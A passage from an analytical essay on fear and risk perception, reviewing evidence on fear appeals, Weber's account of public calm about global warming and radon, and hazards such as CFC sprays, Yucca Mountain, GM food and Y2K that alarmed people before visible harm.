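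In 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of frightening content, the most frightening messages worked about as well as the moderate ones (d = −0.05). The uncertainty runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the most frightening messages could still be modestly more or less effective. It is also unclear whether they made people more afraid than the moderate messages did.

### When fear backfires

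In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that a very frightening message about dental hygiene led people to resist what it said. Psychologists call this response defensive avoidance. People reduce their fear by avoiding the message instead of the danger.

Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts (1966) showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer designed to cause low, medium or high fear. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the more frightened visitors were less willing to have an X-ray but cut down on smoking more. Both responses make sense as ways of managing fear, because smoking less makes cancer less likely, while an X-ray might reveal that the smoker already has it.

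The X-ray result has not turned out to be typical. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals that promoted detection, such as cancer screening, worked at least as well on average (d = 0.35) as those that promoted prevention or healthier habits (d = 0.27). Messages about dental hygiene had an average effect close to zero (d = 0.06), so they did not backfire on average.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, but this conclusion is based on averages for types of message, advice and audience. Some individual samples showed negative effects, including the smokers at the state fair (−1.57) and very anxious people in a 1954 study by Janis and Feshbach (−0.68). With 248 samples, many of them small, some negative results would occur by chance. But the results varied much more than chance alone would produce, so fear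 appeals may well do harm in conditions that nobody has yet identified.

Whether people protect themselves seems to depend more on having something effective to do than on how afraid they are. Researchers distinguish response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, from self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. Several theories hold that frightened people follow advice if they believe both. Some versions predict that a frightening message without this reassurance will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages still helped, but about half as much as those that included it.

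Most of that comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A 2009 experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella tested this more directly. Anti-smoking messages with a strong threat had almost no effect on smokers' intentions to quit when they included little reassurance about quitting (d = −0.01), but a large positive effect when they included a lot (d = 0.81). Each figure is based on more than 270 people.

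Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), as when they recommended a repeated one, such as exercising (0.21). One explanation is that a single act takes less effort. Another is that fear fades, and people have to keep up a habit after it is gone.

### Stopping after one precaution

Weber found that fear may fade after a single precaution. In the early 1990s she studied farmers who were concerned about global warming. They tended to change how they farmed (for example, by irrigating), protect their prices through the futures market, or lobby the government. Hardly any did more than one of these, though a combination might have protected them better. She called this the single-action bias. Her explanation was that worry acts as a warning, which stops once the person takes almost any action.

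James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber later reported a similar pattern in farm practices.

Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (r = −0.52) and less likely to have crop insurance (r = −0.47). But a farmer who can store grain until prices recover needs insurance less, and few farms can afford every safeguard. Weber also cites radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality, but this probably has more to do with attention than with fear.

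The farm correlations are consistent with Weber's account, but ordinary budgeting would explain them equally well. A better test would measure worry before and after people take a precaution. If Weber is right, worry should fall even when the precaution is nearly useless, and the people whose worry falls most should be the least likely to take further precautions.

### Is there a limited supply of worry?

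Weber also warns that alarm about one danger may reduce concern about others, an idea known as the finite pool of worry. Hansen, Marx and Weber tested it on Argentine farmers, who made planting decisions in two imagined scenarios and rated their worry about politics, climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of a bad season. Worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate (r = −0.50 and −0.47).

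This is suggestive, but rating several worries side by side encourages people to rank them. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast may lower his rating for politics to show that climate now comes first, even if he feels no calmer about politics.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, since it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change dropped as the pandemic took over, but they did not find the trade-off in worry that the hypothesis predicts. A new danger seems able to draw attention away from an old one without making people less worried about it. These studies measured stated concern, so they don't show whether visceral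 fear is more limited.

### From vaccination to legislation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people protecting themselves. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified, 202 dealt with health and 43 did not. Getting vaccinated makes a frightened person safer within weeks, but supporting a law on carbon emissions or AI development makes her safer only if a great many others support it too, and in that case she would have been almost as safe if she had done nothing.

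The finding about effective action is therefore hard to apply to collective action. Signing a petition is easy, so self-efficacy is high, but one signature changes almost nothing, so response efficacy is low. A campaign can try to persuade people that they will succeed together, but the experiments on quitting smoking or getting vaccinated do not show whether this reassurance works as well.

Fear's greater effect on one-off actions is more encouraging for campaigners, since these include voting and signing petitions. It suggests that campaigners could more easily use fear to win a referendum than to sustain a movement for ten years. The single-action bias, if it is real, would make a movement even harder to sustain, because signing a petition might relieve people's worry without reducing the danger.

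There is little direct evidence. Thirteen samples in the fear-appeal analysis dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the range of uncertainty was 0.02 to 0.45. Weber cites survey data from Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi in which differences between countries in worry about global warming were associated with differences in willingness to pay more for petrol to protect the environment. Paying more for petrol is at least a collective measure, but worried people may also have judged the danger to be greater, and respondents did not have to pay what they said they would.

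The effect of fear may also depend on whom people are afraid for. In the study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, anxious people were more cautious than others only when choosing for themselves. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, frightening messages changed men's attitudes in the recommended direction when the threat was to their families (d = 0.84), but not when it was to the nation (0.01) or to themselves (−0.52). Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so these results could easily be due to chance. Laws against distant catastrophes mostly protect strangers, and hardly anyone has tested whether fear for strangers leads people to act.

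Governments can also act on a hazard that not every citizen fears. Loewenstein and colleagues note that public alarm has forced officials to act on hazards that experts thought trivial, such as Alar, a chemical used on apples. They suspect that costly measures against more serious hazards may need more fear than the public feels. Fear acts here as political pressure, a different role from the one it plays in a clinic. Weber suggests that worry may be a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for suitable action by the public. For individual precautions, "necessary" seems too strong, because anticipated regret predicted vaccination so well. The word is even harder to defend for legislation, because a law that officials pass on expert advice protects people who never worried about the danger.

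## Why global warming and radon caused little alarm

Weber's 2006 argument about global warming has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Worry drives people to protect themselves, and people who are not alarmed take few precautions.
2. Worry comes mainly from personal experience of harm, and only weakly from statistical descriptions.
3. Few people had suffered serious harm that they could connect with global warming.
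4. Global warming lacks the features that trigger the alarms people inherited from their ancestors.
5. So most people would stay calm, and do too little, until the harm arrived.

The first premise is too strong, as the vaccination studies suggest. This makes the public's calm less important, but it doesn't affect the explanation for that calm, which the other premises are meant to provide.

### Does experience worry people more than statistics?

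Weber illustrates the difference with the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look up its side effects read that up to 1 child in 1,000 gets a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure, and a growing number refuse it. Doctors know the same figures, but they also remember thousands of children who were fine. Card games gave a similar result. Among people who learned what two decks contained by drawing from them, 24% chose a certain $9 over a 90% chance of $10, compared with 72% of people who saw the odds on a pie chart.

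These examples fit the premise badly. In both, people who relied on statistics were more cautious about an unlikely bad outcome than people who relied on experience. Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give recent events the most weight, so they give a rare harm too little weight until it happens and too much just afterwards. That explains why someone who has never been flooded might ignore floods, but not why a written forecast of floods should leave her calm. The vaccine example suggests that the forecast might worry her.

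Weber partly anticipates this problem. She suggests that a hazard's position on the dread and unknown factors might determine whether people exaggerate or disregard a small risk they read about. If so, statistics can frighten people when they describe certain kinds of hazard, and the argument depends mostly on what kind of hazard global warming is.

### Had people experienced any harm?

Weber expected that many regions would be unlikely to see noticeable harm for the foreseeable future, so even farmers and fishermen might not learn from their own work to be alarmed. In the United States, some early effects of warming were pleasant. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2016) found that most Americans lived in places where the weather had improved over the previous four decades, mainly because winters had become milder.

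Weber attributes climate scientists' greater concern partly to their being able to watch changes in the Arctic and on Pacific islands. But many climate scientists work with satellite data and computer models, and have seen no more melting ice than other people have. If they are worried too, statistics must have worried them. Weber accepts that scientists' training makes them rely more on analysis than most people do. The premise that descriptions cause little alarm can therefore still hold for the general public, but not for all readers.

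### Inherited alarms

In 2006 Weber argued that global warming would rate low on dread, but this had not yet been tested. Weber (2020) reports in *Seeing Is Believing* that one of her doctoral students later tested it by adding climate change and extreme weather to the classic list of hazards. Climate change rated far below the average hazard on dread, while extreme weather and natural disasters rated high. The ratings did not depend on whether the researchers used the term "climate change" or "global warming", although the Bush White House had told its agencies to use "climate change" because it sounded more neutral.

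This confirms the prediction about ratings but doesn't explain as much, because a low dread rating is partly just a restatement of the fact that people are calm about the hazard. The contrast with extreme weather is more informative. People dread hurricanes and heatwaves but not the warming that makes some of them worse, so warming may cause little alarm because it is described abstractly.

### What happened to worry after 2006

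Weber called the problem "ultimately self-corrective", because mounting harm would teach people to worry, though perhaps too late. Two decades of further warming have provided a test of sorts. Jones (2026), in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, reports that 44% of American adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change that March, close to the record of 46% in 2020. The full answers are less dramatic. The table combines Gallup's older results with those for 2026 from Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026):

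| Year | A great deal | A fair amount | Only a little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 35% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| 2000 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| 2004 | 26% | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| 2006 | 36% | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| 2026 | 44% | 22% | 12% | 23% |

In 1989, when Gallup first asked, 63% of Americans worried at least a fair amount about global warming. The figure was 72% in 2000 and 66% in 2026, so the public as a whole is hardly more worried than it was in 1989. Opinion has mainly shifted towards the extremes. More people now worry a great deal, but almost twice as many as in 1989 do not worry at all.

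The extremes correspond largely to political parties. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to 6%, its lowest yet. Democrats have become much more worried as the harm has grown, as one would expect from Weber's argument, but Republicans have become less worried over the same two decades of warming. If the effect of experience depends so much on party, experience cannot raise concern as effectively as Weber hoped.

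Even people who say they are worried about global warming show little sign of visceral fear. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,068 American adults in April 2026 for *Climate Change in the American Mind*. They found that 66% were at least "somewhat worried" about global warming, including 29% who were "very worried". But 69% rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, and only 4% discussed it often. This silence doesn't prove that people are calm, since they may be avoiding political arguments, but frightened people would probably talk about the danger more.

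The same survey supports the contrast between abstract and concrete dangers. More people worried that extreme heat (77%) or power cuts (78%) might harm their local area than worried about global warming. However, these worries may have nothing to do with the climate.

### Do floods and heat raise concern?

In that survey, 46% of people said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming. If Weber was right, they should be more worried than the rest, but a correlation between reported experience and worry would not show which came first. People who already worry about global warming may be more likely to blame a hot summer on it. Weber now acknowledges this, remarking that "believing is seeing" as well as the reverse. In a Muhlenberg College (2025) survey, about eight in ten Democrats said they had experienced the effects of climate change, compared with a third of Republicans.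 Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found a similar gap in views about harm to others, with 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans saying that climate change was doing Americans a great deal or quite a bit of harm.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking about specific events or using records of where disasters happened. Studies of floods have produced conflicting results. Lorraine Whitmarsh (2008) found that flood victims in the south of England held much the same views of climate change as their neighbours, perhaps because many saw the flood as a local problem with drains and rivers. A larger British survey by Alexa Spence and colleagues (2011) found that people who had been flooded were more concerned about climate change and more willing to save energy. Both studies compared different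 people at one time, and people who live near rivers may differ from others in many ways.

Hot weather does seem to affect people's views of global warming, but experience is not a very reliable way to learn about it. Ye Li, Eric Johnson and Lisa Zaval (2011) found that people who thought the day was warmer than usual were more convinced of global warming and more concerned about it than people who thought it was colder. One warm day is almost no evidence about the world's climate, and the concern would presumably fade with the next cold day.

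Lasting changes may be harder to notice. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) found that many people in Florida could not detect a five-year rise in local temperatures, and that their beliefs and politics affected their sense of risk more than the rise did. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to measure how remarkable people found the weather. People commented less on unusual temperatures after living with them for a few years. If people's idea of normal keeps adjusting to the climate, slow warming might never feel alarming, however large it becomes. This possibility is a serious objection to Weber's claim that the problem corrects itself.

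Disasters are harder to get used to. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) compared votes on environmental measures in California with maps of wildfires. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, but the effect was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in strongly Republican ones. In Australia, the share of people "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell says the rise was almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20. That is plausible, but there is no way to tell how much concern would have risen without the fires.

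Together, these studies support a weaker version of Weber's premise. Experiencing an event can raise concern, but usually only when people already believe that the event is related to the climate. That belief comes from descriptions, including the statistical ones that Weber expected to have little effect.

### Is climate change distant?

Weber also relied on Trope and Liberman's idea that people think about remote events abstractly and near ones concretely. People expecting a hurricane tomorrow picture boarded windows, but coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years brings little to mind and so causes little feeling. Weber therefore recommended making the consequences of warming seem closer in time and space, and many campaigns have tried to do so.

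van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found that most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. This was not entirely new, as almost half of Americans already thought in 1997 that it had begun. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, describes some of the 27 opinion polls in the review. In one, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said that climate change affected their everyday lives. The answers varied a good deal with the question, and in a British poll only 21% said that it had already affected them significantly.

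Some studies found that people who saw climate change as distant did less about it, but others found no relationship, and a few found the opposite. People who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves could strongly support climate policy, especially if they thought poorer countries would suffer. The review's 30 experimental studies gave very little evidence that making climate change seem closer led people to do more. For example, intentions did not differ between people who watched a video about local effects and people who watched one about distant effects.

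The review damages Weber's advice more than her account of fear. A person who tells a pollster that climate change is happening now has judged when and where it is happening, and under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis she can make that judgement and feel little. The experiments also measured mostly actions and intentions, so they do not show whether the local videos frightened anyone. The review does rule out the simple explanation that people are calm because they think the danger is far off. Either believing that harm is near is not enough to cause fear, or the harm people have in mind (a hotter summer, a higher electricity bill) is near but not very frightening.

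### Frozen lakes and temperature curves

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues found that people's reactions to abstract climate statistics depend on which statistics they see. They told American participants about a fictional town with cold winters, where people skated on the lake. Some participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature in each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers created the graphs in pairs, so that year was as strongly correlated with temperature in one as with freezing in the other.

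Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for the freezing graphs and 6.6 for the temperature graphs. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the difference as d = 0.40, so about 66% of the people who saw the freezing graph would score above the average of those who saw the temperature graph. People who saw the freezing graph also thought the temperature had risen more (7.3 against 6.6), even though only the other group had been shown the temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference in perceived impact.

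In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people whether the pattern had clearly changed at some point. It had not, because the underlying trend was steady, but 73% of people who saw a freezing graph thought it had, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. People who thought so rated the impact of climate change higher. A row of frozen winters followed by a row of unfrozen ones makes it look as if the lake stopped freezing in a particular year, while a slow rise in temperature is easily lost among the yearly ups and downs.

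To test whether people were simply sad about the skating, the researchers relabelled the same two-valued graph "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F", labels unlikely to make anyone sad. The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but people rated the impact about the same with either set of labels when it was clear.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because sorting temperatures into two groups discards information and so weakens their correlation with time. If a lake freezes whenever the winter is cold enough, and temperature has a correlation of 0.59 with the year, freezing will have a correlation of only about 0.47. A freezing graph with a correlation of 0.47 is evidence of more warming than a temperature graph with the same correlation, so people who saw more warming in the freezing graphs may have been partly right. A third experiment used records from real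 lakes and found a similar difference (7.76 against 6.71), but Liu and colleagues had picked the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which would also favour the freezing graphs.

Even with this reservation, the result suggests that a danger does not seem minor merely because it is presented statistically. Both graphs summarized 80 years of measurements, and neither group had ever seen the lake, but one graph was easier to read as something that had happened to a place. The temperature curve still earned a 6.6 out of 10, so the people who saw it were hardly indifferent. The study did not measure fear, however, and people can agree that climate change has greatly affected an imaginary town without being afraid for their own.

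### Radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in soil and rock decays. It seeps into houses through their foundations, and breathing it for years raises the risk of lung cancer. It is almost entirely a statistical hazard, because people can't see or smell it and doctors can't tell which lung cancer patients would have stayed healthy without it.

Americans began to hear about radon after December 1984, when the engineer Stanley Watras arrived for work at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and set off its radiation alarms because of radon in his house. In 1987 staff at the Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon joint first among the environmental causes of cancer they compared, but it was far down the public's list of concerns. The agency later estimated that radon causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, most of them among smokers.

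The risk communication specialist Peter Sandman wrote in the 1980s that only about 5% of homeowners in northern New Jersey had tested for radon, although many lived in houses with dangerous levels. Neil Weinstein, Sandman and a colleague found in 1988 that New Jersey residents tended to think their own homes were less likely to have a problem than their neighbours'. So residents were calm partly because they thought their own risk was low, even if they accepted the statistics for the area. The same may have been true of people in the 2001 poll about global warming.

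Weinstein, Sandman and two colleagues (1998) then ran a field experiment in Columbus, Ohio, where high radon levels are common, to find out what would make people test their homes for radon. The roughly 1,900 participants were undecided about testing or had decided to test but hadn't done it. Some received a video intended to persuade them that homes like theirs were at risk. Others received a video that explained how to test, along with a form for ordering a kit. A third group received both, and a comparison group received neither.

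The two treatments helped different people. Among those who were undecided, the video about risk raised the share who at least decided to test from about 19% to 42%. The video had almost no effect on those who had already decided to test, of whom about 10% ordered a test, compared with 8% of the comparison group. The order form raised the share who ordered to about 32%, and both treatments together raised it to 36%.

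For people who already meant to test, convenience mattered, and more information about the danger had almost no effect. A person who was really frightened of the air in her basement would be unlikely to wait for an order form. That such a small obstacle stopped so many people suggests that they took the risk seriously without feeling much fear. The experiment cannot confirm this, because its videos were designed to change people's estimate of the risk, not their fear.

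### Cost, politics and blame

One alternative to Weber's account is that people ignored both dangers because dealing with them costs money. A radon test is cheap, but sealing and ventilating a house is expensive. James Doyle and colleagues (1991) found that a campaign in the Washington area persuaded many people to buy test kits, but very few of those with high readings fixed the problem. Cutting carbon emissions costs much more. But cost explains people's inaction better than it explains their calm. Being unable to afford an operation usually makes a patient more frightened. Cost could reduce worry if people play down dangers that are expensive to fix, but then the calm would be a result of inaction rather than its cause.

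In 2001, only a third of Americans worried a great deal about global warming, and majorities of both Republicans and Democrats accepted that human activity was causing it. By 2026, 28% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats accepted this. Political identity can explain this split and a great deal about attitudes to climate change today, but not why the public was fairly calm before the parties moved apart. It also does not explain the response to radon, which never became a partisan cause.

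Of the three explanations, the lack of a culprit best accounts for the weak alarm about radon. In 1986 New Jersey planned to use a disused quarry in the town of Vernon as a dump for soil contaminated with radium from an old factory. Radium decays into radon. Natural radon is common in that part of the state, and Sandman pointed out that Vernon's residents had shown little interest in the gas already in their homes. But thousands of people protested against the soil, and the state gave up the plan.

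The comparison is imperfect because the soil was new as well as man-made, and officials were imposing it on people who had no say. Some of the protesters were probably more angry than afraid. Blame also fits global warming less well, since global warming has culprits, though they include nearly everyone who drives a car, and it is hard to be angry with any one of so many. Still, people marched against the soil in Vernon even though its danger was as invisible and statistical as that of the gas in the basements, so those features alone are not enough to keep people calm.

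## Hazards that frightened people before anyone was harmed

The title of Weber's 2006 article ends with *Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)*. A strict reading of "yet" implies that people cannot fear a danger they know only from measurements and forecasts until it does visible damage. Weber did not go that far, but this stronger claim is worth testing because one clear exception would refute it.

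### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and hair spray, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. They argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone.

Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, a magazine article from soon after the National Academy of Sciences reported on CFCs and ozone in September 1976, explains that the damage was too small to observe. Scientists estimated that CFCs had so far destroyed 0.5% of the world's ozone, but natural fluctuations of up to 5% in either direction would have hidden such a loss. The academy's best estimate was an eventual loss of about 7% if CFC use continued. It also calculated that waiting two years to halve CFC use would cause perhaps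 fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later.

Americans changed their habits anyway. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% in 1975, which *Resources* attributes to bad publicity. The whole decrease took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by roughly 30% that year. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), the amount released from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the ban began.

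Companies and lawmakers were partly responsible for this. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other large companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. But Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure and conclude that the market moved faster than the regulators. David Doniger, a lawyer who campaigned against CFCs, recalls in BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer* that shoppers switched very quickly to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays.

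Several things could have made this invisible danger feel real. The threat was to people's own skin. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes a November 1974 petition that already linked spray cans to cancer. Spray cans were also familiar bathroom objects that anyone could stop using that same day. In a February 1975 episode of the television comedy *All in the Family*, a husband picks up his wife's hair spray and calls it a killer.

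This is the best counterexample to the strict claim, but it is better evidence of concern than of visceral fear. Switching to a roll-on deodorant is easy, so a faint bad feeling about spray cans would be enough to make someone do it.

Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest waned once manufacturers had removed CFCs from sprays, although other uses continued. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the earlier decline in CFC use. According to Kasperson, in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*, ozone was not among the environmental worries Americans named in polls in 1983, 1984 and 1985. This resembles Weber's single-action bias on a national scale. But people who had heard about the ban could reasonably have thought the problem was solved, and in the early 1980s the academy also cut its forecast of ozone loss to between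 2% and 4%.

### The ozone hole

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The damage was measurable from then on, so later public reaction can't be used to test the strict claim. But it can be compared with the reaction to global warming, which Americans also knew about mainly from atmospheric scientists. In a Roper poll from December 1987 and January 1988, 47% called the destruction of the ozone layer very serious, and 33% said the same of the greenhouse effect.

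Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a "hole" drew attention that a declining trend never could have. The frozen lakes in Liu and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage over a temperature curve. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar developed the idea in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), which asks why the ozone hole won some public understanding and concern when climate change did not. He argued that ozone had "bridging metaphors", familiar ideas from popular culture that help people grasp an unfamiliar one. Anyone who had watched the starship *Enterprise* under attack knew what happens when rays get through a damaged shield, but global warming had no metaphor that worked as well.

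The link to cancer probably helped too. Susan Solomon, who led early research on the ozone hole, says in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* that people understood changes in the ozone layer would cause more skin cancer.

Ungar's earlier paper, *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992), gives less support to the idea that words and images are enough. Ungar found that scientists' claims about warming attracted little attention until the American drought of 1988, and argued that environmental claims do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". That may be the usual pattern, but no drought or disaster prompted the switch from spray cans in 1975.

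Public fear of the ozone hole is also easy to exaggerate. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that ozone ranked only 14th in public concern among the 28 environmental problems in the Roper poll, though the greenhouse effect ranked lower, at 24th. By the time of the poll, the United States had signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut CFC production.

The Montreal Protocol is poor evidence of public alarm. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) explains the treaty by national self-interest. On the US government's figures, the country had so much to lose from ozone depletion that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined in. By contrast, influential estimates suggested that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change would cost Americans far more than they gained. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont, the largest producer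 of CFCs, expected to earn more from the substitutes. These are good explanations of what governments and companies did in 1987, but they don't explain why shoppers had turned against hair spray twelve years earlier, except that the shoppers' alternatives were also cheap.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for storing the country's most radioactive waste underground. Most technical experts thought deep burial would be safe, and one called the danger "a non-risk", but the public disagreed. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), describe telephone surveys of more than 2,500 people in Nevada, in Southern California and across the country in the autumn of 1989. The median distance at which people were willing to live from such a site was 200 miles. This was twice the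 distance for a chemical-waste landfill, and three to eight times the distances for oil refineries, pesticide factories and working nuclear power plants.

Among Nevadans, 69% said they would vote against the repository and 14% said they would vote for it. By 1991, opposition had risen to 80%, although the mountain still held no waste.

The researchers also asked people for the first thoughts that came to mind when they imagined an underground nuclear waste repository. Including a further sample from Phoenix, 3,334 people gave exactly 10,000 associations. The most common were "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution", and more than 56% fell into two thoroughly negative categories. "Safe" came up 37 times, and hardly anyone mentioned electricity. More than 90% of the Nevadans who rated their own first image as very negative said they would vote against the site, while over half of those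 with a positive first image said they would vote for it.

Fear was only part of this reaction. People also answered "evil", "disgusting" and "stupid", and 68% of the national sample doubted that the Department of Energy would promptly disclose an accident. Many thought it unfair to send the waste to a state that had not produced it. Self-interest explains less than one might expect, because people across the country had much the same associations as Nevadans, and only 273 of the 10,000 expressed a wish to keep the waste out of their own area.

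The case fits the strict claim better than it first appears. Nobody had died because of Yucca Mountain, but people had died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Slovic and colleagues think the bombings attached older fears of radioactivity to something real. The government's weapons plants had also leaked so badly that officials expected the clean-up to cost more than $150 billion. Defenders of the strict claim can say that people had seen damage, though from another source. But this is a large concession, because it means that a site that had harmed nobody could frighten people by association. The radium-contaminated soil in Vernon seems to have frightened people in the same way.

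### Genetically modified food

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less than for ordinary purée, and it sold well. By 1999 they had withdrawn it. Nobody had fallen ill from it, but publicity had turned against genetically modified food. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that a diet of modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society later judged his experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food".

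The nickname gave people an image of modified food, and eating it meant taking it into their bodies. Some people also seem to have thought of genes as a kind of contaminant. In a survey that George Gaskell and colleagues reported in 1999, only about a third of Europeans correctly rejected the statement that modified tomatoes contain genes but ordinary ones don't.

Disgust may have mattered as much as fear. In a 2016 study, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetically modified food. Of the opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Those who agreed were more disgusted than other respondents at the thought of eating it, and disgust predicted support for restrictions even after the researchers accounted for how people judged the risks and benefits. Edward Royzman and colleagues have since argued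 that the feeling is better described as fear. Either way, a feeling seems to have influenced people's views separately from their estimate of the danger.

As in Nevada, the fear followed a real disaster. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance about beef, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people and killed some of them. British shoppers in 1999 therefore had good reason to distrust official statements about food, whatever they thought of genetic modification. Americans had no recent scandal like this, and in the 1990s they ate far more modified food with much less protest. If the image of tampered food were enough by itself to cause alarm, it should have alarmed Americans too.

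### The year-2000 fault

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so engineers expected some of them to read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Few people could judge how serious the failures would be, but the date was known in advance. If fear grows as a danger approaches, it should have grown through 1999.

The polls only partly support this. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who had heard "a great deal" about the problem rose from 39% in December 1998 to 70% in late 1999. When Gallup read out a list of possible precautions, the share who planned to stockpile food and water rose from 26% to 42% over the same year, but the share who planned to withdraw all their money from the bank fell from 16% to 6%. When people had to name their plans unprompted, about 23% mentioned storing food, almost the same as in March. The rise to 42% may therefore reflect more people agreeing that the precaution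 sounded sensible, rather than more people intending to take it.

Most people do not seem to have been very frightened. In Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected*, only one in five expected major problems in their own lives. CBS News' *Poll: Americans OK With Y2K* reports that, after the date had passed, about a quarter said they had stocked up on food or water and 61% said they had done nothing. Only 1% had experienced any problem. By about two to one, people credited the lack of problems to the repair work rather than to the danger having been exaggerated.

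Some people who prepared for Y2K were worried about what other people would do. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) describes a survey of 515 people in the Chicago area, in which 40% wanted to store bottled water and 36% wanted to withdraw extra cash. Many respondents expected no computer trouble but thought their neighbours might empty the shops. Precautions like these can spread even if hardly anyone fears the original hazard, because each person only has to believe that others fear it.

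People now remember the episode as more alarming than it seemed at the time. In a much later YouGov survey, 72% of Americans aged 30 and over remembered most other people being at least somewhat concerned, but only 7% remembered their own family stockpiling supplies.

The fault is still a modest exception to the strict claim, since millions of people prepared for a failure that nobody had yet seen. A fixed date and some easy precautions were apparently enough to get them to prepare. Few people did more than that, perhaps because the danger had no obvious link to the body.

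### Can a film take the place of experience?

If people fear what they can picture, a film might frighten them about a disaster that has never happened. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its effects on the people around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million people watched it, according to EBSCO's article *The Day After*.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Their questions included how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Reports of opinion polls had suggested that the film changed little, but Schofield and Pavelchak disagreed. Both could be partly right, because a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing which weapons policy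 they support.

The effect of such a famous film is hard to measure. People who missed it still read about it and heard their colleagues discuss it, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. Nuclear war was also a real danger in 1983, with Hiroshima within living memory and two superpowers in an arms race.

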